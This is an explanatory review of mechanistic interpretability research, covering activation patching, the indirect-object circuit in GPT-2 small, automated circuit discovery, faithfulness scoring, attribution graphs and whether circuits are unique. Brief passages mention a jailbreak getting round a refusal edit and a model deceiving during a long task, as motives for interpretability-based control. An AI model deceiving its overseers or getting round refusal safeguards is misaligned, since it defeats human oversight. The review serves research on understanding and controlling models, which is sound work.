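# Do circuit-level interpretability findings generalise to controlling large deployed language models?

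## What a circuit is and what controlling a deployed model requires of it

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how neural networks compute their outputs. One of its main products is the circuit, a small set of a model's internal parts, and the connections among them, that carries out one behaviour. Researchers have described circuits for copying a repeated phrase, comparing numbers and choosing the right name in a sentence. Much of this work is motivated by safety. If engineers knew which parts of a language model produce a harmful behaviour, they might be able to switch it off more reliably than by training the model on examples of good conduct. But most known circuits come from small models and short, uniform prompts. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), calls the step from explaining a model to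 reliably controlling it an open challenge.

### The parts of a transformer

Today's AI assistants run mostly on transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the higher the probability the model gives it of being the next token. The model writes a paragraph by repeating this process for each new token.

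*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) sets out the account of the steps between a transformer's input and output that much circuit research relies on. The model first turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. This is the starting value of the residual stream, a running total that the model keeps at each token's position. Every layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back.

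A layer has two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between positions. At a given token, a head puts weight on certain earlier tokens (it "attends" to them) and copies part of what their residual streams hold into the current one. An MLP block, short for multi-layer perceptron, works on each position separately and transforms what is already there. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into logits. Leaving aside some rescaling, the arithmetic is a plain sum:

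> final state = embedding + (attention 1 + MLP 1) + (attention 2 + MLP 2) + … + (attention L + MLP L)

Here L is the number of layers, and each attention term is the sum of the outputs of that layer's heads. Since every component contributes its own term, a researcher can remove or replace one term and observe the effect on the rest of the computation.

The same picture can be drawn as a graph, with each head and MLP block as a node and an edge wherever one component reads what another has written. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) define a circuit as a sparse part of this graph that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance on a task. They stress that a different way of drawing the graph, selecting edges or scoring the outcome can yield a different circuit.

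### Activation patching and ablation

An attention head may be active while the model answers even if the answer doesn't depend on it. Researchers test for dependence with interventions such as activation patching, in which they save a component's activity on one prompt, then substitute it for the same component's activity while the model runs on another prompt.

*PatchLens* (2026), a paper on presenting such techniques to non-experts, gives a simple example. The model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A third run repeats the Colosseum prompt but replaces the activity at one layer and position with the activity from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output shifts towards "Paris", that activity carried information about which landmark the prompt named. Researchers repeat this test across layers and positions. They often measure the shift as a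 logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong answer.

The pair of prompts determines what the experiment can detect. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that patching into the Colosseum sentence from an Italian version would locate the parts of the model that handle language, while patching from a sentence about the Louvre would locate the parts that handle the landmark. The experiment cannot detect anything the model does identically on both prompts.

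The direction of copying also matters. Suppose a researcher has a clean prompt and a corrupted one that lacks the key information. Copying a component's activity from the clean run into the corrupted run tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the answer, while copying in the other direction tests whether it is necessary. The two tests can disagree. If either of two heads can produce the answer alone, breaking one changes nothing, so the necessity test misses both. The sufficiency test misses both heads when the answer needs them together, because restoring only one changes nothing.

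Ablation, a less precise method, removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero, to its average over many prompts, or to its value on another input.

### An example: finding the indirect object

GPT-2 small is an early OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how it completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). The team generated the sentences from 15 templates and 100 English first names. Across 100,000 examples, the model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with a mean logit difference of 3.56 between the two.

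A model can solve the task by collecting the names, discarding any name that occurs twice, and outputting what is left. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits and found groups of attention heads that implement roughly this procedure.

- Duplicate Token Heads act at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and write a signal that the name has already occurred, and where. Induction Heads, which depend on Previous Token Heads in earlier layers, supply a similar signal by another route.
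- S-Inhibition Heads (S for subject, here John) act at the last token. They pick up the signal and steer later heads' attention away from "John".
- Name Mover Heads also act at the last token. They attend to a name and copy it to the output. With "John" suppressed, the name they copy is "Mary".

The team could also use this mechanism to reverse the model's preference. The S-Inhibition Heads pass on which name to avoid and which position to avoid, and position matters more. When the researchers patched in activity with both pieces of information inverted, the logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, meaning the model now preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary".

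The full circuit has 26 heads in seven groups. Of the remaining two groups, Negative Name Mover Heads lower the right answer's score, and Backup Name Mover Heads do little in normal operation but take over when the ordinary Name Movers are missing. Wang and colleagues found the backup heads when they removed all the Name Movers at once to check for copies they had missed. To their surprise, the logit difference fell by only 5%.

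To check the circuit as a whole, the team ablated the attention heads outside it and found that the model kept 87% of the logit difference, a measure known as faithfulness. They replaced each ablated head's activity with an average rather than zero, because later components may depend on a head's usual output level and zeroing had given noisy results. They left all the MLP blocks intact in this test. When they separately removed every MLP block after the first, the model could not do the task at all, so the circuit of attention heads depends on MLP computations that nobody had explained.

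### Explanation, transfer and control

A result like this can be used to support three different claims, which discussions of interpretability often conflate. The explanation claim is that these components account for the behaviour on the prompts the researchers used. The transfer claim is that they also account for it on other prompts or in other models. The control claim is that intervening on them changes the behaviour as intended, in real use, without damaging other behaviours.

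Explaining a behaviour requires patching and ablation on a stated set of prompts, ideally alongside the same tests on an equal number of random components. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that if ablating a circuit changes behaviour on the tested prompts, this shows only the effect of that ablation on those prompts, not that the behaviour arises nowhere else in the model. In their example, an edit that makes a model refuse harmful requests under test conditions gives no assurance against a new jailbreak, a prompt written to get round refusals.

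Showing that a finding transfers therefore requires new evidence, from prompts or models that differ from the original ones in the ways real use will. A model may have several routes to the same answer, and the original prompts may have exercised only one. New prompts can also remove something the mechanism relied on. For example, when both names occur twice in an IOI prompt, GPT-2 small gives the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time. How much variety is enough is a matter of judgement. In *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, Sanchez and Yu (2026) ask for at least dozens of diverse tasks before an interpretation method is called transferable, and observe that researchers frequently validate such methods on only a handful of very specific examples.

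Controlling a deployed model also requires testing interventions on realistic inputs, counting how often they work, and checking what else they change. A good explanation of a circuit may not be enough for this. In the IOI circuit, the Name Movers copy the name in normal operation, but removing them does little to stop the model from producing it, because the Backup Name Movers take over. Shared components cause a different problem. Two of the circuit's Induction Heads are also among the five heads in GPT-2 small that respond most strongly to repetition in random text, so disabling them to change how the model handles names would probably disturb its copying in general.

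Evidence that many papers would accept as showing what a set of heads does may not show that those heads can be used to control the model. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, studied three larger models, of 7 to 8 billion parameters, all trained to follow instructions. In one of them, Qwen2.5-7B, removing five heads damaged arithmetic on clock times. Restoring the leading head's activity on the prompt repaired 82% of the damage, and a simple classifier could read information about the task from the selected heads. Quirke then moved the heads' activity from an addition prompt into a matching subtraction prompt. If the heads carried an instruction to add, the model should have started adding. The log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209, but it rose by 1.338 when the activity came from a control prompt that asked for no change of operation.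 The heads had carried general context, so they did not work as a switch between addition and subtraction.

Quirke ran the full test on only about 8 of 15 combinations of model and task, and does not rule out a usable switch in untested components. The test is also stricter than transfer in the sense above, which requires only that the same head matter in a new prompt. The test requires the head's activity itself to work there, though this is the relevant requirement for control.

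An intervention can also succeed when the explanation behind it is wrong. Quirke cites earlier work in which an edit changed a model's output through a dormant pathway that the model had not been using for the behaviour. An engineer who only wants the effect may accept this, but has little basis for predicting where the effect will stop.

### How deployed models differ from the ones researchers study

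A deployed model is one that the public or an organisation uses on inputs its makers do not choose. GPT-2 small is a poor stand-in for such a model, partly because it is so small. It has 12 layers, while GPT-3, the 2020 successor to the GPT-2 family, already had 96. Small models are still common in circuit research. In 2026, for example, Bayat Makou and colleagues worked with five models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters from Pythia, a family built for research.

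The components have changed too. In GPT-2, each attention head computes its own keys, which help determine where it attends, and its own values, which determine what it copies. Meta's Llama 3 uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values. Other recent models, such as DeepSeek-V3, replace the single MLP block with a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some of many smaller blocks.

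Such changes may not make circuits harder to find. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) compared Pythia with Qwen2.5, which has grouped-query attention, on the IOI task. Ablating one head removed at least 80% of the logit difference in each of three Qwen models, while the Pythia models required ablating two to five. The families also differ in training data and method, so architecture may not be the cause. In the two larger Qwen models, the critical head was in the first attention layer, where ablating a single head also severely impaired factual recall. Intervening on a head that many behaviours depend on is a poor way to control just one of them, even if ablation finds the head easily.

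GPT-2 small was only pretrained on text, whereas developers also post-train an assistant to follow instructions and refuse some requests, and they keep updating it. A circuit found before this further training may work differently afterwards.

The inputs differ most. Wang and colleagues used English templates of a sentence or two and studied the prediction of a single token. Users write in many languages, paste in long documents and ask for several things at once. One result on input length is slightly reassuring. When the team patched in S-Inhibition activity from sentences with longer openings, the logit difference hardly changed (3.57 against 3.56), provided the two mentions of the subject stayed the same distance apart. But those sentences were still much shorter than a long document. Output length is a harder problem. Barez and colleagues note that most methods for finding circuits trace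 the computation behind a single token, and that behaviours that unfold over many tokens remain difficult to isolate. Much of what people would want to control, such as deception during a long task, unfolds over many tokens.

Someone who has a circuit for refusal in a small open model may need to decide whether to rely on it in a deployed assistant. The easiest checks use the original data to test whether the circuit accounts for refusal there, whether it is the only circuit that does, and whether it is specific to refusal. The next checks vary the input's wording, language, number of operations and length, and then the model's size, design and further training. The last step is to test the intervention itself and whether a simpler method would have worked as well. Failing an early check does not prove that the intervention will fail, since edits sometimes work for the wrong reasons, but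 it removes the reason to trust the intervention on untested inputs.

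## Finding a circuit and scoring it on its own data

Wang and colleagues found the indirect-object circuit largely by hand, through individual patching experiments. That is too slow for large models, so researchers now usually have an algorithm score the model's edges and keep the highest-scoring ones. The resulting circuit is then given a faithfulness score. Anyone hoping to use the circuit for control needs to know how much that faithfulness score depends on the researcher's choices rather than on the model.

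### From a behaviour to a circuit

*Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) describes the workflow that most circuit studies share. The Greater-Than task, a common test case for GPT-2 small, illustrates this workflow. The details here follow *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024).

1. Choose a behaviour, a set of prompts that elicits it and a metric. The prompts look like "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", which the model should complete with a number above 41. The metric is the probability of all the valid endings minus the probability of all the invalid ones.
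2. Pair each prompt with a contrasting one. Here the start year changes to 1701, so the model no longer has a reason to avoid low numbers.
3. Score every edge by how much the metric changes when that edge carries its activity from the contrasting prompt, and average the scores over the dataset.
4. Keep the smallest set of top-scoring edges that preserves enough of the behaviour, usually at least 80%, on held-out prompts that played no part in the scoring.

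As in any patching experiment, the contrasting prompts determine what the search can find. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out that if the contrasting prompt in the IOI task replaces a name with a random one, the search finds whatever makes the model prefer the right name to a random name. This isn't quite the same as finding what makes the model produce the right name.

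Held-out prompts guard against a circuit that fits only the particular names or years in the training set. MIB's private test set, for example, uses names and objects that don't appear in the public data. But held-out prompts normally come from the same templates as the training prompts, so they provide little evidence about other wordings. A smaller problem with step 4 is that the score on the held-out prompts is no longer independent if those prompts are also used to choose the circuit's size. Bayat Makou and colleagues avoided this by choosing the size on one set of prompts and reporting results on another.

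### Three ways to score edges

The obvious way to do step 3 is to patch each edge separately and rerun the model each time. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, so this takes over 32,000 runs per prompt. A larger model has more edges, and each run takes more compute.

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which still tests edges one by one but removes them as it goes. It starts at the output and works back towards the input. At each component, it takes every incoming edge in turn, replaces what the edge carries with the activity from the contrasting prompt, and measures how far the model's predictions have moved from those of the intact model. The measure is usually KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions match and grows as they differ. With G for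 the full model, H for what remains of it so far and D for the divergence, the rule is:

> remove the edge if D(G, H without the edge) − D(G, H) < τ

The threshold τ sets the size of the final circuit. ACDC tests each edge on what is left after earlier removals, so it can keep an edge that became important only after its substitute was removed. On Greater-Than, it kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and researchers had previously found all 68 by hand.

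Besides taking a lot of compute, ACDC gives results that depend heavily on the threshold, the metric and the choice of contrasting prompts, and in one case even on the order in which it visited the edges. It also tends to miss components that work against the right answer. On IOI, it never recovered the Negative Name Mover Heads with logit difference as the metric, and with KL divergence it recovered them only at very small thresholds.

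Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces the repeated runs with an estimate. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, run the model once on each prompt of a pair, then make one backward pass, the calculation that training uses to find how sensitive the output is to every internal value. The score of an edge is:

> (z′ − z) · ∇L

Here z is what the edge carries on the original prompt, z′ is what it carries on the contrasting prompt, and ∇L is the slope of the loss L (the metric with its sign reversed) at the input of the receiving component. The score is the change from z to z′ multiplied by the slope on the original prompt. Three passes are enough to score every edge in the model.

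The estimate is accurate only if the slope stays roughly constant between z and z′, and often it doesn't. In a small model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found that EAP scores accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in the true patching effects (R² = 0.27) and overestimated those effects by about a factor of two. EAP still matched the published circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks, but Syed and colleagues acknowledge that those circuits are imperfect, which weakens this evidence. They recommend using EAP to discard most edges with little compute and then running ACDC on the rest.

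EAP fails badly when the slope at the starting point is zero, because the edge then scores zero however much it matters. Hanna and colleagues fix this with integrated gradients, hence EAP-IG. They blend the contrasting input with the original one in m steps, measure the slope at each step and use the average:

> (z′ − z) · (average of ∇L over m points between the two inputs)

They use m = 5, so the method takes roughly five times as much compute as EAP. The method can also use KL divergence as the metric, which plain EAP cannot, because the intact model's divergence from itself is at its minimum, where the slope is zero.

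Hanna and colleagues compared the methods on six tasks in GPT-2 small. The methods differed most on subject-verb agreement and on naming a word's category. On subject-verb agreement, EAP's circuits preserved none of the behaviour until they contained 1,000 edges, partly because they lacked the edge from the input to the first MLP block. But on IOI, with logit difference as the metric, the circuits from both estimates levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits built from real patching scores quickly passed 0.8.

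Different estimates can also select different components. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared EAP-IG with relevance patching, which replaces the slope with another measure of importance. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, where 1 means identical and 0 means nothing in common.

### The faithfulness score

Most recent studies define faithfulness as:

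> f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

The metric m is usually the logit difference between the right answer and the answer to the contrasting prompt. G is the full model, C is the circuit with everything outside it ablated, and ∅ is the empty circuit, with everything ablated. The denominator is the gap in m between the full model and the model with the relevant information removed, and f is the share of that gap that the circuit closes.

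Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4.0 and the empty circuit's is −1.0. The empty circuit's value is negative because the model runs entirely on activations from the contrasting prompt and favours that prompt's answer. These numbers and those in the table are illustrative.

| What runs normally | Logit difference | Calculation | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit A | 3.0 | (3.0 + 1.0) / (4.0 + 1.0) | 0.8 |
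| Circuit B | 5.0 | (5.0 + 1.0) / (4.0 + 1.0) | 1.2 |
| Circuit C | −1.5 | (−1.5 + 1.0) / (4.0 + 1.0) | −0.1 |

Circuit B favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does. This can happen when a circuit leaves out components that normally reduce the model's preference for that answer. Real scores can be much higher than 1.2. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a faithfulness of 3.48 for a circuit in Pythia-70m that handles one type of temporarily ambiguous sentence. Such a circuit produces the behaviour but poorly describes how the full model does so.

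Some published scores use a different formula. The 87% for the IOI circuit is the circuit's logit difference divided by the full model's, with no baseline subtracted. Circuit A would score 75% by that method instead of 80%.

### Completeness and minimality

A faithful circuit can still lack important parts. A circuit is complete if it includes everything that matters for the behaviour, including components that reduce the model's performance. For example, the IOI circuit without its Backup Name Mover Heads could still be faithful in normal operation, but removing the ordinary Name Movers would damage it far more than it would damage the full model.

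Wang and colleagues tested completeness by making the same ablations in the circuit and in the full model, then checking that the two still behaved alike. Hanna and colleagues consider this test resource-intensive and note that nobody knows how to choose sensible ablations for it. Instead, they select edges by the absolute size of their scores, so that edges with harmful effects can be included. They still suspect that one of their best-scoring circuits left out some harmful heads.

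Minimality requires that a circuit contain nothing unnecessary. Without it, faithfulness and completeness would be trivial to achieve, because the whole model satisfies both perfectly. Hanna and colleagues aimed for circuits with 1–2% of the edges that recovered at least 85% of performance. There is no natural cutoff, so any circuit reflects someone's decision about how much faithfulness to give up to make it smaller.

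### How the choice of ablation changes the score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, rescored the IOI circuit with several variations on the original test. Wang and colleagues had ablated whole attention heads by replacing their activity with an average, and only at certain token positions. When Miller and colleagues ablated individual edges instead, which fits the circuit's definition better, the median score rose well above 100%. Using activity from another prompt instead of averages lowered the score, as did ablating at every position. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gave substantially higher scores than averaging across prompts first and then calculating one percentage. Seven earlier studies they reviewed had each used a different procedure.

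Different ablations test different things, so not all of this is measurement noise. Every IOI prompt calls for a name, so a head's average activity still carries the information that a name comes next. Setting the activity to zero destroys that information. To pass a test that zeroes activity, a circuit must therefore include the parts that work out that a name comes next, whereas a circuit tested with average activity only has to choose the right name.

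Miller and colleagues demonstrated the same point in a tiny transformer that other researchers had compiled from a known program, so its true circuit was not in doubt. One of its edges carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same on every prompt. Swapping in activity from another prompt therefore changes nothing, but zeroing the edge breaks the model. Three discovery algorithms that swapped activity between prompts had seemed to fail on this model because the reference circuit included that edge. All three scored perfectly against the circuit defined by swapping activity instead of zeroing it.

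An average score also hides wide variation between prompts. For the IOI circuit, scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts, and they recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average. This variation matters more for control than for explanation, because a safeguard has to work on each prompt it is applied to.

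### What the MIB benchmark found

Mueller and colleagues tried to make methods comparable by fixing the prompts, the contrasting prompts and the ablation. They used four models, from GPT-2 small to the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1, plus a small model trained to contain a known circuit. They measured faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, so that the result wouldn't depend on the choice of size, and plotted it as a curve. Methods that find helpful components have a larger area under the curve. The area between the curve and the line where faithfulness is 1 measures how far the circuits' behaviour is from the full model's, so zero is best, and faithfulness above 1 counts against a method.

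EAP-IG did best on average on both measures. On IOI in the smallest Qwen2.5 model, its distance was 0.02, compared with 0.15 for plain EAP and 0.72 for randomly chosen edges. Patching every edge individually, which EAP-IG approximates, gave a distance of 0.49. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples for exact patching because it runs so slowly. They also note that the effect of ablating one edge imperfectly predicts the effect of ablating many together. That limitation also applies to EAP-IG, so its success doesn't show that it estimates individual effects correctly.

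In the benchmark, small circuits seem to capture less of a model's behaviour on more realistic, less uniform tasks. In Llama-3.1 8B, the best method's distance was 0.01 or less on IOI and arithmetic, but 0.09 on simple multiple-choice questions about colours, 0.11 on easy school science questions and 0.18 on harder ones. The model's own ability doesn't explain this, since it answered 79% of the harder science questions correctly but only 71% of the IOI prompts. The best method still did much better than random edges, which scored about 0.74 on all of these tasks.

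*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that, in a later competition on the same benchmark, combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable contributions were both particularly effective ways to improve on a single method.

MIB's main comparison does not include ACDC, and Bayat Makou and colleagues found a task where ACDC does far better than EAP-IG. The task was to copy a token from an earlier repetition. At the circuit sizes ACDC chose, EAP-IG's circuits recovered 2–15% of the model's accuracy in the four larger Pythia models, while ACDC's recovered 79–99%. EAP-IG needed two to five times as many edges to recover even half of the accuracy. EAP-IG ranks edges separately, which can leave gaps in a pathway, and one missing link may be enough to stop the model from producing the right token. MIB's metric is less sensitive to such gaps because it averages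 a logit difference over many circuit sizes. However, the full ACDC extraction took about 736 GPU-hours for models of at most 1.4 billion parameters, so EAP-IG may be the only practical option of the two for a large deployed model.

### Edge-level and source-level evaluation

After choosing an ablation method, researchers still have to decide which connections to ablate. Suppose a circuit includes the edge from head A to head B, and head A also sends its output to fifty other components. Edge-level evaluation preserves only the edge from A to B, while source-level evaluation preserves all of A's outgoing edges because A is the source of at least one edge in the circuit. Most circuit studies have used something like source-level evaluation.

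Bayat Makou and colleagues compared edge-level and source-level evaluation on a core set of edges that ACDC selected under all five of their ways of sampling the input tokens. The core's accuracy was higher at source level, by 22 percentage points in Pythia-70m and by 85 points in Pythia-1.4b. Across models, it ranged from 12% to 62% at edge level and from 51% to 99% at source level. Complete circuits did much better than the core at edge level. The core's results still show that a source-level score can make a seriously incomplete set of edges look almost sufficient, and that the problem can be worst in the largest model.

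How much this matters depends on the intended use. Disabling a whole head affects all of its outgoing edges, so a source-level test is close to that situation. But if an intervention relies on a particular pathway, for instance to block one use of a head without affecting its other uses, only an edge-level score is relevant evidence.

### Attribution graphs

The methods above need many matched pairs of prompts, and they produce circuits made of whole heads and MLP blocks, which may each do several unrelated jobs. In 2025 Anthropic researchers published a method that avoids both problems and applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a publicly deployed assistant. The method produces an attribution graph, a map of how the model arrived at its output on one prompt.

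The researchers first build a replacement model. They train a second network to reproduce the outputs of the MLP blocks using many features, only a few of which are active at any time. Each feature is meant to represent one recognisable concept. Separate error terms capture whatever the features fail to reproduce.

The researchers then run one prompt and draw the graph. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs, and its edges show how much one node contributed directly to another. To make these contributions add up, the method holds the attention patterns fixed at their values in the original model. Most nodes contribute little, so the researchers prune them. They also group similar features.

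The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers amplify or suppress a feature in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports a short, preliminary example. When told that it was a preschool student, Claude 3.5 Haiku said it did not know the square root of 27, although it answered correctly without that instruction. The graph showed a path from "preschool student" to features for young children, then to features for speaking as a child, and then to "I don't know". A feature for problems that are hard to solve also contributed. The researchers amplified one of the child-speech features while asking the model how old it was. The model said it was five years old, instead of giving its usual reply that it was an AI made by Anthropic. This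 is good evidence that the feature can make the model talk like a child, but weaker evidence that it caused the original "I don't know", because the test used a different question.

The method often fails to give a clear answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), the main collection of results on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues reported that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful cases captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. A graph cannot explain a path that runs through its error terms. It also treats attention patterns as fixed, so it can show what information a head moved but not why the head attended where it did, which is most of the mechanism in a task like IOI.

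Learned features may also not be the right units. In a separate part of the MIB benchmark, Mueller and colleagues found that features from sparse autoencoders, a closely related kind of network, were no better than the model's raw activity for locating known concepts.

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) examines attention directly. Its method, ACC++, also traces a single prompt, but it needs no replacement model, patching or contrasting prompt. For each head that attends to a particular token, ACC++ finds a small set of signals from earlier components whose removal would stop the head from attending there. It then repeats the process for the components that sent those signals. On IOI prompts in Gemma-2 2B, the resulting graphs had 87 nodes on average, compared with 688 for the method's predecessor. However, the signals were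 harder to interpret in this model than in a smaller one. An automated procedure found descriptions that passed a statistical test for 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small, but for only 31% in Gemma-2 2B.

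## Checking whether the circuit is unique and specific to its task

A faithfulness score near 1 shows that a set of edges can produce a behaviour on the tested prompts, but a quite different set might score just as well. The score also does not reveal whether the circuit consists mostly of parts that the model needs for every task, in which case disabling it would disable many other abilities.

### How many circuits can fit one behaviour

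Statisticians call a model identifiable if data can determine a unique set of values for its parameters. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual standards of mechanistic interpretability similarly allow only one explanation. They used networks small enough to check exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

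One way to explain such a network is to find a circuit and then work out what its neurons compute. The team ran every possible circuit on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried interpreting each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, and found an average of 536 interpretations per circuit that fitted the neurons' activity.

The other way is to start with a candidate algorithm and look for neurons that behave like its intermediate steps. To test a match, the researcher changes one step in the algorithm, makes the corresponding change in the network and checks that the outputs still agree. The team tried two algorithms and found perfect matches for both, 159 in all.

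When the team widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by the circuit-first method rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates, so a model that performs many tasks may have fewer alternative explanations. XOR also has only four possible inputs, so matching its behaviour rules out few candidates. Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may not have the problem, but argue that anyone who expects it to disappear at scale needs to show why.

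It does not disappear in GPT-2 small. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched deliberately for circuits that do the same task with different edges. Their method learns which edges to keep by minimising a total penalty:

> penalty = task error + λ₁ · circuit size + λ₂ · incompleteness + λ₃ · overlap with earlier circuits

The λs set the weight of each term. Incompleteness is high if the model can still do the task without the circuit. The last term, which is new in this work, pushes each search away from edges that earlier searches selected.

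On the IOI task, the team found two circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges that shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of all the distinct edges in the two circuits. With all other edges set to zero, each circuit ranked the right name above the wrong one on every test prompt. But in the full model, neither circuit could make up for the loss of the other. Removing either one cut accuracy to about 46%, roughly the level of guessing, even though over 90% of the other circuit's edges remained. Either the few shared edges are crucial or the rest of the model interferes with the remaining circuit.

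Across 20 searches, the circuits used 7,382 different edges but shared only 11. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that the task has no essential core. Their own results partly contradict this, because the model still chose the right name more than 90% of the time with only the 11 shared edges running. With just three edges, leading from the input through the first MLP block and one attention head to the output, it was right 86.7% of the time.

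Those three edges also show that testing one edge at a time can be misleading. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, while removing any two cut it to about 31%. When the team excluded all three, the search failed on the full dataset but succeeded on each of the two name orders separately. The usual workflow hides such differences on mixed datasets because, as Rai and colleagues point out, it can return only one circuit.

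### Different edges, same computation

If two searches return different circuits, the model may be using two mechanisms, or the two circuits may be different descriptions of one mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues tried to distinguish these possibilities by changing the input in a way that should not change the task. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again. The model has to produce the target word.

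The team drew words from four bands, based on how often they occur in Pythia's training text, and added a control condition that mixed the bands. With three samples of prompts per condition and five models, this gave 75 circuits.

In Pythia-1.4b, most of the difference between circuits from different bands came from running the search again on new prompts. Circuits from different bands shared on average only 37% of their combined edges, but two circuits from the same band shared only 39%. These repeated searches found circuits that worked equally well. A circuit's accuracy on another sample from its band was 99–102% of its accuracy on its own sample.

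The team then tested whether the differences between bands affected what the circuits did.

- They started with the edges selected in all five conditions and added the edges found for only one band. This helped the other bands 81–97% as much as it helped that band.
- They kept every edge selected in at least three of the five conditions. This shared core recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' performance in all the models above 70 million parameters.
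- They replaced the model's activity on a prompt from one band with its activity on a prompt from another. In the same four models, the output followed the substituted activity at least 94% of the time, about as often as when both prompts came from the same band.

Bayat Makou and colleagues call this pattern phantom specialisation, meaning that circuits look different but do the same thing. But whole circuits were not perfectly interchangeable. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits found on rarer words reached 92% accuracy on common words, while circuits found on common words reached only 72% on rarer ones. The researchers attribute this to size, since the rarer-word circuits were larger and contained most of the edges in the common-word circuits.

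Circuits would also appear interchangeable if the method never detected real differences, so the team tested it on a task with two known mechanisms. The first token of each prompt told the model either to copy a word from the prompt or to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. The researchers trained ten small transformers, and seven learned both rules. In six of those, ablation confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and the memorised table on MLP blocks. The method distinguished the two mechanisms in all six. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79 and circuits for different rules by 0.21, and the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

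This makes the negative result on word frequency more credible, but the control used tiny models with mechanisms that were unusually easy to separate. The researchers say the control does not show that the method would detect competing mechanisms in a pretrained language model. They also studied only one model family and varied only word frequency. A smaller replication on subject-verb agreement again found different edges and broad transfer. Neither study could detect specialisation at particular token positions or in features within a component, because the circuits treat each edge as a single unit at every position.

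Differences between circuits are sometimes real. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) reports that Gemma-2-2B used different circuits depending on whether the first or second number in an addition had more digits, and that swapping the two could change accuracy by more than 20%.

Bayat Makou and colleagues found a large core shared between circuits, and Chen and colleagues found almost no shared core, but the two results are compatible. Chen and colleagues penalised overlap between circuits, so they measured how different working circuits can be rather than how different they usually are. They also counted an answer as right if the correct name outscored one other name. Bayat Makou and colleagues required the correct word to outscore every other word in the vocabulary, so fewer circuits can pass their test.

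### Testing a circuit against explicit hypotheses

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) introduces three statistical tests of the claim that a circuit is the mechanism for a task.

- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit should be about as likely to outscore the full model as to fall short of it. The team allowed a probability between 40% and 60%.
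- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the remaining model's score on a prompt should be unrelated to the full model's score. If the two scores still vary together, something relevant to the task lies outside the circuit.
- Minimality: each edge in the circuit should matter more than an irrelevant edge would. To estimate how much an irrelevant edge matters, the team added random paths to the circuit and measured the effect of removing edges from those paths.

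The team applied the tests to six published circuits. Two came from transformers compiled from known programs, and both passed every test. The other four came from trained models, and none passed the equivalence test. In toy transformers, a circuit for copying repeated text passed the other two tests, and a circuit for completing Python documentation passed only minimality. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits from GPT-2 small failed all three tests.

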